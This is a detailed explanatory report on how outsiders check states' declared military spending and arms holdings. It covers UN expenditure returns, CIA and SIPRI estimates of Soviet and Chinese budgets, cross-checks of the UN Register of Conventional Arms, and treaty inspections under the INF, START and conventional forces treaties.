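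SIPRI compared the returns with other data and found that military pensions were the most common omission, followed by support, administration and command, and then paramilitary forces. SIPRI draws its own figures from budgets, central banks, international organisations and a questionnaire. Most of these figures come from the same governments that file the returns, so they are not an independent measurement. The comparison can still expose an omission, but only if the government publishes the missing item elsewhere.

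Leaving out pensions can be enough to make declared budgets incomparable. In the returns for 2024, pensions made up about 16 per cent of Australia's declared total, 17 per cent of Austria's and 39 per cent of Argentina's. Omitting them would have lowered Argentina's reported spending by that much without any change in its forces. The League's experts wanted states to publish ordinary pensions but not count them towards any spending ceiling. In a 2010 paper, the UN and SIPRI questioned whether the form needed to include pensions, since they often have little effect on other countries.

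UNODA's *Military Expenditures* describes publishing the figures as a way to encourage "their verification and analysis", which leaves that work to readers. They can convert currencies, add missing pensions where another source gives them, and follow the trend of a country that reports regularly. The 2025 report contains no figures to work from for four of the five permanent members of the Security Council.

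## Estimating another state's spending from outside

A government that distrusts another's declared budget, or never receives one, can try to estimate the spending itself. During the Cold War, Western specialists either counted the other state's forces and priced them, or started from its official budget and added military items paid for under other headings. The United States mostly counted and priced forces when it studied the Soviet Union, while most analysts of China start from the official budget.

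### Counting forces and pricing them

The Soviet Union published its defence spending as a single budget line, which barely changed during the 1970s while its forces grew. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) therefore made its own estimate using a method it called direct costing, or "building block". By 1977, it had been developing this method for about twenty years.

Analysts listed the Soviet forces and the new equipment they received each year, using satellite photographs and other intelligence. They then estimated what each item cost to buy, man and run, multiplied each price by the number of items, and added up the results. According to *Russian Military Budget Expenditures*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org, only the CIA worked this way, because the method needs so much data. It worked poorly for research, where there were no finished weapons to count.

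The CIA calculated totals in both dollars and roubles. The dollar total was an estimate of what the United States would have had to pay for the same forces, with American factories building the weapons and the soldiers drawing American pay. The rouble total was an estimate of what the forces cost the Soviet Union. Analysts often had no Soviet price for a weapon, so they estimated what an American manufacturer would charge and converted that into roubles, using a ratio for that kind of equipment.

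These ratios varied widely. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), prepared for the agency's director, lists Moscow's missile defences at 100 million roubles or $165 million, and interceptor aircraft at 300 million roubles or $720 million. A rouble therefore bought $1.65 worth of missile defence and $2.40 worth of interceptors.

Suppose Estria uses this method on Norland, which pays 100,000 soldiers 50,000 crowns each and buys 200 tanks at 25 million crowns each. The true total is 10 billion crowns. If Estria's analysts miss ten tanks, they get 9.75 billion, which is 2.5 per cent too low. If they count every tank but think each costs 12.5 million, they get 7.5 billion, which is 25 per cent too low. When they learn the real price, their estimate will rise by a third, although Norland has bought no more tanks. Their estimate in dinars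 will stay at 26 billion, because it uses the prices Estria pays for its own soldiers and tanks, which they already know.

### The CIA's revision of 1976

In 1976, the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles because it had concluded that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than it had assumed. Its count of the weapons and its dollar estimate hardly changed.

Most of the increase was in investment, meaning the purchase of equipment and the construction of facilities. In 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, told a congressional subcommittee that investment fell from about 40 per cent of Soviet defence spending in 1960 to about 20 per cent in 1972. After the revision, the agency put it at about 40 per cent since 1970. Because the revision also doubled the estimated total, the estimate for investment roughly quadrupled. If the old total was 100, the estimate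 for investment rose from 20 to 80 and the estimate for everything else from 80 to 120.

The new figure meant that the Soviet arms industry was less efficient and the burden on the economy heavier than Americans had thought, not that Soviet forces were twice as strong. To express that burden as a share of national output, the CIA also needed an estimate of that output. *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its Soviet analysis, explains that official statistics were too few and too flawed, so the agency built its own national accounts from Soviet handbooks, economic journals and newspapers. An error in those accounts would change the military's calculated share even if the spending estimate was right.

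William Lee, a former CIA analyst, and the economist Steven Rosefielde thought the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending were too low. Rosefielde argued that the agency's prices missed improvements in the quality of new Soviet weapons. The economist Franklyn Holzman thought the dollar comparisons made Soviet spending look too high, partly because they valued Soviet conscripts' labor at the pay rates of American volunteers. Under that method, a US Army pay rise increases the estimate of Soviet spending.

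Dollar comparisons also depended on which forces analysts included. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* puts the cost of Soviet strategic attack forces in 1976 at almost three times that of the American forces. This figure includes a large Soviet force aimed at targets near the Soviet Union, and the United States had no direct counterpart to it. For intercontinental forces alone, the Soviet cost was about twice the American cost.

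In the 1980s the CIA also revised its view of the trend, calculating that Soviet spending had grown more slowly between 1976 and 1982 than in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Its analysts thought growth had since picked up, but had weaker evidence for the latest years. Noel Firth and James Noren, who had worked on the estimates, later wrote a history defending the building-block method. Their defence is most convincing for the physical forces, which the agency could observe. The rouble prices were always the weaker half of the calculation, as the 1976 revision had shown.

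In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government announced a defence budget several times larger than the old single-line figure. Soviet officials had by then conceded that the old figure left out weapons purchases and research, which confirmed the Western view that it was grossly incomplete. Outside analysts doubted the new figure too. It was still well below the CIA's estimate, and the Soviet state set the prices of the weapons it bought, so those prices could be lower than the cost of production. A ministry could therefore have reported every rouble it paid and still understated the labour and materials its forces used.

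### How SIPRI adds to China's budget

In March 2026 China announced a defence budget of 1.9096 trillion yuan ($276.8 billion) for the year, according to Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). The 7 per cent increase was slightly smaller than the 7.2 per cent of each of the previous three years. Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026) quotes Beijing's claim that its spending "remains comparatively modest" as a share of national output, per head and per member of the armed forces. These ratios do not help show whether the declared total is complete.

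SIPRI generally accepts a government's figures until it finds convincing evidence against them. It makes an estimate when the official figure covers less than SIPRI's definition of military spending. *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021) explains how SIPRI does this for China. The table gives the paper's figures for 2019.

| Item | Billion yuan | Where the figure comes from |
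|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 1,213 | Published |
| Research outside the defence budget | 172.6 | An estimate for 2011, raised each year in line with central government spending on science |
| Pensions and payments to demobilised soldiers | 139.9 | Published in civilian budgets |
| People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force | 123.6 | Published in the public safety budget |
| Coast guard | 11.1 | Half of an outside estimate of its budget, raised in line with the number of its ships |
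| Arms imports outside the defence budget | 0.5 | An older estimate that SIPRI phased out by 2020 |
| Military construction outside the defence budget | 0.1 | Published |
| Total | 1,660 | |

SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending is 37 per cent above the official budget. Nearly 60 per cent of the 448 billion yuan that SIPRI adds is for pensions, the armed police and construction, which China publishes in other budgets. This part of the gap comes from a difference in definition, and any reader of Chinese budgets can find it. Research is the largest item that China does not publish. SIPRI estimated it by subtracting what civilian agencies reported from central science funding and assuming that 90 per cent of the remainder was military.

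Tian and Su also found that SIPRI had been adding too much for military construction. Its older method came from a 1999 study by the political scientist Shaoguang Wang, who assumed that 5 per cent of China's capital construction was military because that had been the average between 1949 and 1979. This assumption produced an estimate of 69.4 billion yuan for 2019. Tian and Su found budget documents that put the central government's military construction at 96 million yuan, less than one seven-hundredth of that estimate. The true figure is probably higher than 96 million, because China describes its island-building in the South China Sea as civilian. They knew of estimates of the islands' cost, but considered none reliable enough to use.

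Arms imports had stayed in the estimate for a similar reason. China's official defence budget averaged about $11 billion in 1991 and 1992, of which roughly $3.6 billion a year would have gone on equipment, including research, repairs and Chinese-made weapons. Yet China signed contracts worth about $2 billion with Russia over those two years, so it was reasonable to suspect that the money came from another account. By 2019 the official budget left nearly $60 billion for equipment, and China made almost all its own weapons. Tian and Su noticed that nearly every Western publication that still put imports outside the budget either cited Wang's inference or gave no evidence, so repetition had made the view look like a consensus.

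### Hidden items and exchange rates

SIPRI (2026) estimates China's military spending in 2025 at $336 billion, or 1.7 per cent of national output. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this with an official budget of $246.5 billion and an estimate of $341 billion by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. It gives the US Defense Department's range as 32 to 63 per cent above the official figure. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the department's 2024 report gave a higher range of $330 billion to $450 billion.

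If SIPRI's proportion for 2025 still holds, the 2026 budget implies spending of about $377 billion. The Defense Department's percentages would imply between $365 billion and $451 billion.

Independent scholars have reached higher totals. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) adds much the same items as SIPRI and then adjusts for what the yuan buys inside China. *Estimating Foreign Military Investment* (Yerger, Hodgins and Ma, 2024), from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, uses SIPRI's figures for the police, coast guard and pensions but estimates more for research. For example, it counts half the research budgets of the universities with the closest military ties, largely because one of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology, spent 52 per cent of its research money on defence in 2018.

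| Estimate | Official budget | With added items, at the market exchange rate | After adjusting for Chinese prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI, 2025 | $246.5 billion | $336 billion (1.36 times official) | Not calculated |
| Fravel and colleagues, 2024 | $232 billion | $333 billion (1.44 times) | $471 billion (2.0 times) |
| Yerger and colleagues, 2020 | $187 billion | $265 billion (1.42 times) | About $500 billion (2.7 times) |

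At the market exchange rate, the three estimates nearly agree on how much to add to China's official budget, although they are not fully independent because both American teams drew on SIPRI's work. Most of the remaining difference comes from the conversion. Fravel and colleagues estimate a final total $239 billion above the official budget. Added items account for $101 billion of that gap and conversion for $138 billion, or 58 per cent. About $89 billion of the conversion amount comes from revaluing money that China had already declared.

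Conversion matters even more in the Johns Hopkins estimate. Yerger and colleagues attribute 55 per cent of their total to it, but that share appears to include spending on the police, pensions and coast guard. All the spending they list totals 1.83 trillion yuan, or $265 billion at the market rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar. Conversion therefore adds about $235 billion, or three quarters of the gap.

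They calculate a separate exchange rate for each part of the budget and combine the three in a weighted geometric average:

1.87^0.23 × 4.18^0.35 × 4.78^0.42 ≈ 3.67 yuan to the dollar

The three rates cover personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Each rate's exponent is that category's share of military spending, averaged across the two countries. Replacing a rate of 6.9 with one of 3.67 nearly doubles the dollar total.

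The two teams disagree most about equipment. Fravel and colleagues use a World Bank rate of 9.3 yuan to the dollar, which implies that China pays more for equipment than the market rate would suggest. They argue that advanced weapons depend on imported technology or costly efforts to replace it, and that low wages cannot offset these expenses. Replacing 4.78 with 9.3 in the formula would reduce the Johns Hopkins total from $500 billion to about $375 billion.

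Yerger and colleagues tested their own rate against the reported prices of four Chinese weapons and found ratios between 2.15 and 3.91 yuan to the dollar. The average ratio would raise their total to $540 billion, and the lowest would raise it to $590 billion. But four weapons are a small sample, some of the prices come from reported export deals, and a Chinese destroyer may be less capable than the American one it is compared with. The World Bank's rate is no more reliable, since it covers machinery and equipment in general. The same 1.83 trillion yuan could therefore be worth anything from $375 billion to $590 billion, and the uncertainty is mostly about prices, as it was with the Soviet Union in 1976.

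### Whether the official Chinese figure is informative

Some analysts consider China's declared budget a fair, if incomplete, guide to its military spending, and they can point to a narrowing gap between the budget and outside estimates. According to CSIS, the US Defense Department thought in 2002 that true spending might be four times the official figure. In an older comment, a SIPRI researcher put the institute's estimate a little over 50 per cent above the budget, with a substantial margin of error, and already doubted claims that true spending was at least double the budget. Tian and Su think that some spending once outside the budget has moved into it or ended.

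The declared figure also gives a good idea of the trend. Between 2010 and 2019 the official budget grew by a factor of 2.27 and SIPRI's estimate by a factor of 2.32. The official budget makes up nearly three quarters of SIPRI's total, however, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. SIPRI lists Chinese government documents as the sources for its estimate, so it would miss a fund that appeared in none of them.

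Other analysts think the official figure hides too much to be useful. Yerger and colleagues object that China publishes a total with little detail. They also found that some defence conglomerates state in their accounts that they leave out spending by laboratories that do classified work. In *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, Beaver (2024) compares the dispute to the one over the Soviet budget and wants the United States to train economists to do that kind of estimating again.

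China's official figure is not as poor as the Soviet Union's was, which limits the comparison between them. China's declared budget rose roughly tenfold between 2000 and 2019 as its forces modernised, whereas the Soviet figure stayed almost flat during a build-up. But Beaver is right that analysts need evidence from outside the accounts. Yerger and colleagues could not calculate Chinese spending weapon by weapon because they lacked the prices.

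Counts of weapons can still rule out extreme claims. In 2023 Dan Sullivan, a US senator, said that China probably spent close to $700 billion on defence. Fravel and colleagues reply that a country spending that much should have more modern combat aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than China has. They also object that the highest estimates include items such as veterans' benefits and the coast guard for China but not for the United States. Counting the same items for both countries, they estimate that the United States spent $1.2–1.3 trillion in 2024 and that China spent 36 to 38 per cent of that.

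### What an outside estimate can prove

An outside estimate can expose a gross omission, because the declared budget plainly could not pay for the state's forces. The Soviet budget failed this test for decades, and the Chinese budget of the early 1990s looked doubtful on the same grounds. An estimate can also give the order of magnitude and general trend of spending, if analysts use the same definitions and price basis throughout. SIPRI deliberately puts consistency over time ahead of close comparison between countries.

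Analysts could not use such an estimate to enforce a narrow ceiling. If a treaty had limited China's military spending to $350 billion in 2025, at market exchange rates, SIPRI's estimate would have put China within the limit. The Defense Department's percentages would have given a range of $325 billion to $402 billion, so China could have been complying or as much as $52 billion over.

A ceiling set in yuan, with an agreed list of items, would remove disputes over conversion and definition, but not over unpublished spending. Yerger and colleagues and SIPRI both assume that 90 per cent of the science funding at agencies that publish no accounts is military. Yet Yerger and colleagues estimate 118 billion yuan for 2021, while SIPRI estimates about 170 billion for 2019, because it projects an old figure forward instead of using each year's appropriations. The difference is about 3 per cent of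 SIPRI's total for China. If inspectors accused China of exceeding its ceiling by that much, China could reply that they had used the wrong method for one item.

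## Comparing two parties' reports of the same arms transfer

When a state buys tanks abroad, at least two governments know how many it received. If each reports the number separately, outsiders can cross-check the two figures without estimating a price or visiting a depot. The main source for these comparisons is the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, a public record of the international trade in major weapons.

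The General Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had drawn attention to what imported weapons can do. Each year the UN asks members to report their arms exports and imports for the previous calendar year, but reporting is voluntary. The form has seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. Exporters enter how many items they sent to each country, and importers enter how many they received from each. Neither has to give prices. UN officials publish the returns but do not check them.

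Suppose Norland sells Estria 40 tanks. Norland should report exporting 40 tanks to Estria, and Estria should report importing 40 tanks from Norland. If Norland reported only 25, anyone comparing its report with Estria's could see the discrepancy, even if Norland let in no foreign inspectors.

Comparing two states' reports of the same arms transfer works only if both states file a return, use the same definition of a tank and count the delivery in the same year. They must also not have agreed beforehand on what to say. The UN's experts wrote common definitions for the seven weapon categories but could not agree on when a transfer takes effect, so each state applies its own rule. Germany, for example, reported exporting a submarine to South Korea in 1992, when the parties signed the papers. The South Korean navy did not commission it until January 1993, which is probably why South Korea left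 it out of its return for 1992.

### How often the two reports agree

Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf (1993), in *Arms Watch*, checked the first year's returns for SIPRI and found 192 transfers. In 51 of them, one of the two states had filed no return, which left 141 to compare. The exporter's and importer's figures were within 15 per cent of each other, which counted as a match, for 51 of the 141 (36 per cent). In another 17, both states reported the transfer but their figures differed by more than that. In the other 73, one state reported a transfer that its partner had left out.

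Later counts found no better agreement. Chalmers and Greene (1997), in *Developing the UN Register*, found that importers' returns matched 40 of the 96 exports in 1996 that could be checked. SIPRI (2015) examined the returns filed that year on 2014 transfers, before several large exporters had reported. In 50 cases where both states had filed returns, the figures matched exactly in 5 and differed in 6, and only one state had reported the transfer in the other 39. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, worked from the individual lines of each return and found 20 matches.

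| Year of transfers | Count by | Reports that could be compared | Matches | Difference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Laurance and colleagues | 141 transfers | 51 (36%) | 15% |
| 1996 | Chalmers and Greene | 96 exports | 40 (42%) | Not stated |
| 2014 | SIPRI | 50 transfers | 5 (10%) | None |
| 2017 | Wezeman | 81 export lines | 20 (25%) | 25% |
| 2017 | Wezeman | 53 import lines | 20 (38%) | 25% |

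These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 1992 and 2014 counts include transfers that either side reported, while the others start from one side's list. Combining the export and import lines for 2017 gives a match rate between 18 and 25 per cent, depending on how many of the unmatched lines describe the same transfer. That is well below the 36 per cent for 1992, although Wezeman accepted larger differences between reports. Some of the fall may come from counting single lines instead of whole transfers, but there is no sign that states now report more consistently.

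Many of the disagreements were between allies with little to hide from each other. For 1992, the United States reported sending 492 tanks to Greece, which reported receiving 347. The United States also reported sending 109 missiles and launchers to Japan, which reported receiving 76. Germany reported delivering 6,462 rockets to Britain, France and Italy, but none of the three reported receiving them, perhaps because those countries were helping to produce the weapon. Laurance and colleagues found no evidence that any government had cheated.

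US reports matched especially badly, with customers' figures agreeing with only 18 per cent of US exports in 1996. One cause is that the United States does not count weapons it leases or lends, because it still owns them, but the countries that receive them often count them. Greece, for instance, reported seven leased American frigates in 1992.

### What a match or a mismatch means

A match is good evidence if the two governments compiled their figures separately. Governments seem to have done so in the first year, when even matching returns rarely used the same wording. But a government can wait for its supplier's return and copy it. Iran often filed late, and Chalmers and Greene noted in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* (1999) that its returns for the first five years always exactly matched those already submitted by its suppliers, notably China. Whether Iran copied the figures or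 had agreed them in advance, its returns added little to what China had already reported.

Chalmers and Greene thought that some disagreement was healthy, and that consistently perfect matches could indicate collusion. In 1997 a group of UN experts encouraged states to consult each other to prevent or resolve discrepancies. Resolving them after publication is useful because readers can see both the original figures and the correction. But if governments consult before they file, their returns will match more often, and a match will be weaker evidence that the figures are accurate.

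When both sides report a transfer but give different numbers, they agree that it took place, and each knows whom to ask about the difference. South Africa reported exporting two Impala combat aircraft to Cameroon in 1997, while Cameroon reported importing six. South Africa checked its records, found it had made a mistake and sent the UN a correction. This is how the Register should work, but the correction depended on South Africa's willingness to check its records.

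A transfer that only one side reports is harder to interpret. Hungary reported importing 100 T-72M1 tanks from Belarus in 1996, but Belarus had reported no exports to Hungary for that year or any earlier one. Hungary had no obvious reason to report tanks it hadn't received, so Belarus's report was more likely the wrong one. The returns alone cannot show whether Belarus hid the sale, meant to count it in a later year or lost track of it. To find out, someone would have had to see the contract and shipping papers. Counting the tanks in Hungary would have shown whether they had arrived, but not why Belarus left them out.

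Some reports are unreliable, however. For the same year, Turkmenistan reported exporting 530 tanks and 134 combat aircraft to Russia, which reported receiving none. Chalmers and Greene suspected that Turkmenistan had entered its own stock of weapons on the export form, in which case the weapons never left the country.

When one state withholds details of a transfer, outsiders can sometimes find them in the other state's report. Australia acknowledged importing American missiles or launchers in 2017 but gave the number as "Not declared". The American return listed four. Saudi Arabia filed nothing for 1992, so Laurance and colleagues reconstructed its imports from its suppliers' returns: 483 armoured vehicles, 175 artillery pieces, 11 combat aircraft and more than 50,000 rockets. These figures provided new information about Saudi Arabia, but their accuracy depended on the exporters' reports.

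Comparing reports cannot reveal a transfer that neither side reported. Russia delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus in 2017, and neither state included them in its return to the Register. Wezeman suggests that omissions like this could result from mistakes or from an agreement between the two governments. Secrecy seems an unlikely motive here, because the delivery had been public knowledge since the middle of the year. Outsiders learned of it from announcements and would have had no reason to suspect it from the Register alone.

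### Weapons with no second reporter

If Norland builds 40 tanks in its own factory, no foreign government has a record of delivering or receiving them. The same problem arises when a country assembles foreign weapons from kits or makes them under licence. According to SIPRI, India's return for 2014 left out the many Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft it had produced in these ways. A reader could not tell from India's reported imports how fast its forces were growing.

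The UN originally expected to extend the Register to home production and to holdings, the weapons a state already has. Expert groups failed to agree on this in 1994 and 1997, and reporting both remains optional. In its *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), UNODA asks only states "in a position to do so" to provide these figures. By late 2022, only four states had reported home production for 2021 (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, 2022). More reports would make the Register more complete but would not provide a cross-check, because only one government would be reporting each weapon.

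Taiwan's imports also have no second report to compare, because Taiwan is not a UN member and the UN does not ask it for returns. SIPRI estimates that deliveries to Taiwan, including 24 Mirage combat aircraft and three frigates, made up 62 per cent of French arms exports in 1997, but France left them out of its return. The United States listed its sales to Taiwan in a footnote, and China stopped reporting in protest. Chalmers and Greene advised suppliers to leave Taiwan out of their returns if China would not participate otherwise. China was reporting again for 2017, but the dispute shows that a government can have diplomatic reasons to omit a sale that is already public.

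A seller and buyer who both want secrecy can leave a transfer out, and these are the transfers other states would most like to know about. The Register also excludes illegal sales by private dealers. Even an accurate entry may not identify the final user. Ukraine reported sending tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya in 2007. After pirates seized another shipment the next year, investigators concluded that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Ukraine's public report helped the investigators press Kenya for an explanation, but a matching entry from Kenya would not have revealed the diversion.

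### The claim to cover 90 per cent of the arms trade

In 2026 UNODA was still estimating that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume, based on fairly consistent reporting by the largest exporters. The estimate is plausible because the trade is so concentrated. According to SIPRI figures cited by Holtom and colleagues, the five largest exporters accounted for 75 per cent of the volume between 2012 and 2021, and the largest twenty for 98 per cent, so a few dozen returns could cover almost all of the trade.

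For years, participation fell without much reducing this coverage. A record 124 states reported for 2001, but by September 2022 only 41 had reported for 2021. Many of the states that dropped out had previously filed nil returns, which declare no exports or imports of the listed weapons. Nil returns fell from 59 per cent of all returns in the early 2000s to 10 per cent for 2020. They are still useful, because a nil return contradicts any exporter's report that names the state as a customer. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar (2020), in *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls*, identified a more serious gap. They could not find returns for 2018 from the United States, China or France on the UN's website, though they said these states might have filed returns that the UN had not put online.

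Like the UN's spending reports, the Register has since regained some participants. August 2026 slides from the ATT Secretariat, which administers the Arms Trade Treaty, show 72 returns for 2025, or about 37 per cent of UN members. They also show 65 returns for 2021, so late returns had added 24 to the 41 counted by September 2022.

The treaty explains part of the recovery. It has been in force since December 2014 and requires its parties to report annually on the same seven categories, plus small arms. They can now let the secretariat pass this report to the UN, and 41 of the 70 that reported for 2025 did so. This saves officials from filling in a second form and can add reports from importers that would otherwise have filed nothing with the UN. But when a government sends the same figures to both bodies, the second report does not independently confirm the first.

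In its treaty report, a party may list the transfers it authorised instead of those that took place, so an exporter's licences may not match an importer's deliveries. It may also leave out information it considers sensitive for commercial or security reasons, or keep the whole report from the public. Of the 64 states that had reported for 2021 by October 2022, 20 kept their reports private. In August 2026 the ATT Monitor, which tracks how the treaty is working, judged that only 23 per cent of parties had filed a report detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent.

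UNODA's 90 per cent is also an estimate of the trade that at least one side reports, and both sides confirm much less. Nine of the ten largest exporters of 2013–17 reported for 2017, but only three of the ten largest importers did. Wezeman accepts the 90 per cent for exporters and puts the importers' coverage at well under half of the trade. For 2017, he counted 222 export lines that named a recipient and concerned weapons the Register covers. Importers' returns matched 20 of them, or 9 per cent. Measured by number of items, the match was higher, at a quarter or somewhat more, but nearly all of those items were missiles.

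Even the exporters' 90 per cent may be too high if it counts all of a state's exports as covered once that state files a return. The United States filed a return for 2017 but left out 18 attack helicopters delivered to South Korea. Russia also filed one but left out up to 15 combat aircraft and 15 attack helicopters for Egypt. Neither South Korea nor Egypt filed a return that year, so cross-checking could not have caught either omission.

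## Counting declared weapons on site

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over troop cuts in Central Europe, but they never agreed on how many troops were there. NATO's opening estimates were 925,000 ground troops for the Warsaw Pact and 777,000 for itself. According to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981), the Warsaw Pact declared no figures until June 1976, when it reported 805,000 ground troops. NATO's estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher, but the two sides' figures for air force personnel differed by only 17,700.

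The East had first proposed that each side cut its forces by about 17 per cent. Like the Soviet proposal on military budgets of the same year, this needed no agreement on totals. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to about 700,000 ground troops, and in 1978 the East accepted that ceiling, provided that NATO accepted the Eastern data. The Warsaw Pact would have had to remove 105,000 men according to those data, but more than 255,000 according to NATO's. Eastern diplomats called the discrepancy a bogus issue that NATO was using to put off serious talks. NATO replied that without an agreed starting figure nobody could work out the cuts or check later that both sides had kept to the ceiling.

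Neither side could prove its troop count. Satellites can photograph barracks and rows of tanks, but they cannot show whether a regiment is at full or half strength. The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* calls manpower the principal "currency" of the negotiation, and NATO's manpower figure was an estimate that the allies had agreed among themselves. The estimate was also subject to change. In July 1973, three months before the talks opened, two White House aides warned Henry Kissinger that the CIA had just found at least 70,000 more Soviet ground troops in the area than it had thought, raising its figure from 390,000 to about 460,000. NATO could not easily publish the evidence for such numbers without showing the Soviet Union how it gathered that evidence.

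The East had the opposite difficulty. It could have let visitors count the men in every barracks it named, but it could not have shown that there were no others. It offered totals but no visits. NATO proposed inspections in 1979. The following year the East said that it could accept some "special procedures", but these were meant to ensure that withdrawn troops did not return, and would not have checked the starting figure. Bluth, who used archives that opened later, writes that the East wanted to keep its advantages while limiting West German forces. That is hard to reconcile with the East's claim in Vienna that the two alliances were already equal.

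The Soviet position changed in the late 1980s. In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures on its forces for the first time, still claiming rough parity. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* quotes the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as saying that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics". American officials disputed many of the numbers, especially those for NATO, but the newspaper's *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* quotes one as saying they were "in the right ballpark". New talks opened that March, based on counting weapons rather than soldiers, because tanks are easier to define and have serial numbers. By then the Soviet Union had also been admitting American inspectors to its missile bases for months.

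### Lists, visits and serial numbers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States created for this treaty, describes the list as the baseline for every later visit. Its inspectors carried scales, measuring tapes and cameras to check that what they found matched the list. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, and an American and a Soviet officer signed the inspection report together.

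A total ban is the easiest rule to check, because a single missile found after the deadline is a breach, so nobody needs to know the total. The INF inspections were still limited, since many of the missiles stood in other countries, whose governments had to consent to the visits. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* adds that several of those countries had missiles of their own, which they destroyed unilaterally and without INF inspectors.

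Later treaties set ceilings on weapons, so inspectors had to check the totals. Suppose Norland may keep 500 tanks. It first gives its treaty partners a list of its tanks, with the depot and serial number of each. In the first months, foreign inspectors carry out baseline inspections, visiting some of the depots and comparing what they find with the list. From then on, Norland sends a notification whenever it moves, scraps or adds a tank, to keep the list up to date. Inspectors continue to visit at short notice and name the depot they want to see only after they have landed. Between visits, the partners rely on national technical means, chiefly satellites.

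Serial numbers make inspections much easier. If Norland secretly has 60 tanks too many, inspectors who can only count tanks would have to visit every depot on the same day to prove it, because Norland could move tanks from one depot to another between visits. If every legal tank's serial number is on a list, inspectors can prove a violation by finding a single tank whose number is not listed.

Inspectors can also use the serial numbers to check destruction over time. On 6 August 1992 an American-led team arrived at a repair plant in Wuensdorf, in eastern Germany, where 100 armoured vehicles were due to be scrapped. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections*, the team watched workers destroy two of them and recorded the serial numbers of all 100. A different team could then visit at the end of the month and confirm that the other 98 were gone,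 without anyone guarding them in the meantime.

The treaties on strategic nuclear arms applied the same method to missiles and bombers, each with its own identifier. General Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency told a Pentagon briefing that START, the first of these treaties, was the most intrusive arms control treaty to have entered into force. Its baseline inspections lasted 120 days. The Straight Arrow News article *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that under START's successor, New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year and could hold 18 inspections annually. The buzb.uz article *New START expires* puts the totals over ten years at more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications, or about seven notifications a day.

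The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had to cover far more sites. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Periods*, a chapter from a history of the treaty's inspections, inspectors gave 36 hours' notice of their arrival and then had between 1 and 16 hours to name a site. The host normally had to get them there within nine hours. A battalion could hide a few tanks in that time, but it could hardly move all of them without being seen by a satellite or a neighbour.

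A state could not refuse an inspection of a site it had declared. Inspectors could also request a "challenge inspection" anywhere else, in an area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse within two hours. It then had to assure the other side that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. The treaty also forbade states to conceal equipment from satellites, so a government that refused a visit might still have to account for equipment seen in satellite images.

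### The Soviet weapons that left the count

The conventional forces treaty ran into trouble before inspections began. On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, delegates from 22 states laid out their declarations on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace and collected copies of one another's. An American negotiator recalled, in an account preserved by the Federation of American Scientists, that the exchange had the "aura of a bazaar". Within days, US officials told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet declaration was short by 20,000 to 40,000 weapons.

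Most of the missing weapons were east of the Ural Mountains, the eastern boundary of the area the treaty covered. In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 141,780 tanks, artillery pieces and armoured vehicles west of the Urals. When the treaty was signed, it declared 63,870 there, a drop of 55 per cent. It had destroyed, exported or converted some, including more than 4,000 tanks, and moved tens of thousands of others east of the Urals. No rule forbade this, because no state had yet signed the treaty.

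The Soviet figures held up on this point. Shevardnadze had sent them to the US Secretary of State, James Baker, in October, and in January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000–3,000 items. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that further American objections "stood on thin ice". The declaration was largely correct about the zone it covered, but most of the weapons moved out of that zone still existed, a train journey away. The move also reduced the number of sites that foreigners could visit. The Soviet Union had been expected to declare about 1,500 units and sites for inspection but declared fewer than 1,000. Because the treaty set the number of baseline inspections at a fifth of the declared sites, the other parties lost about 100 visits.

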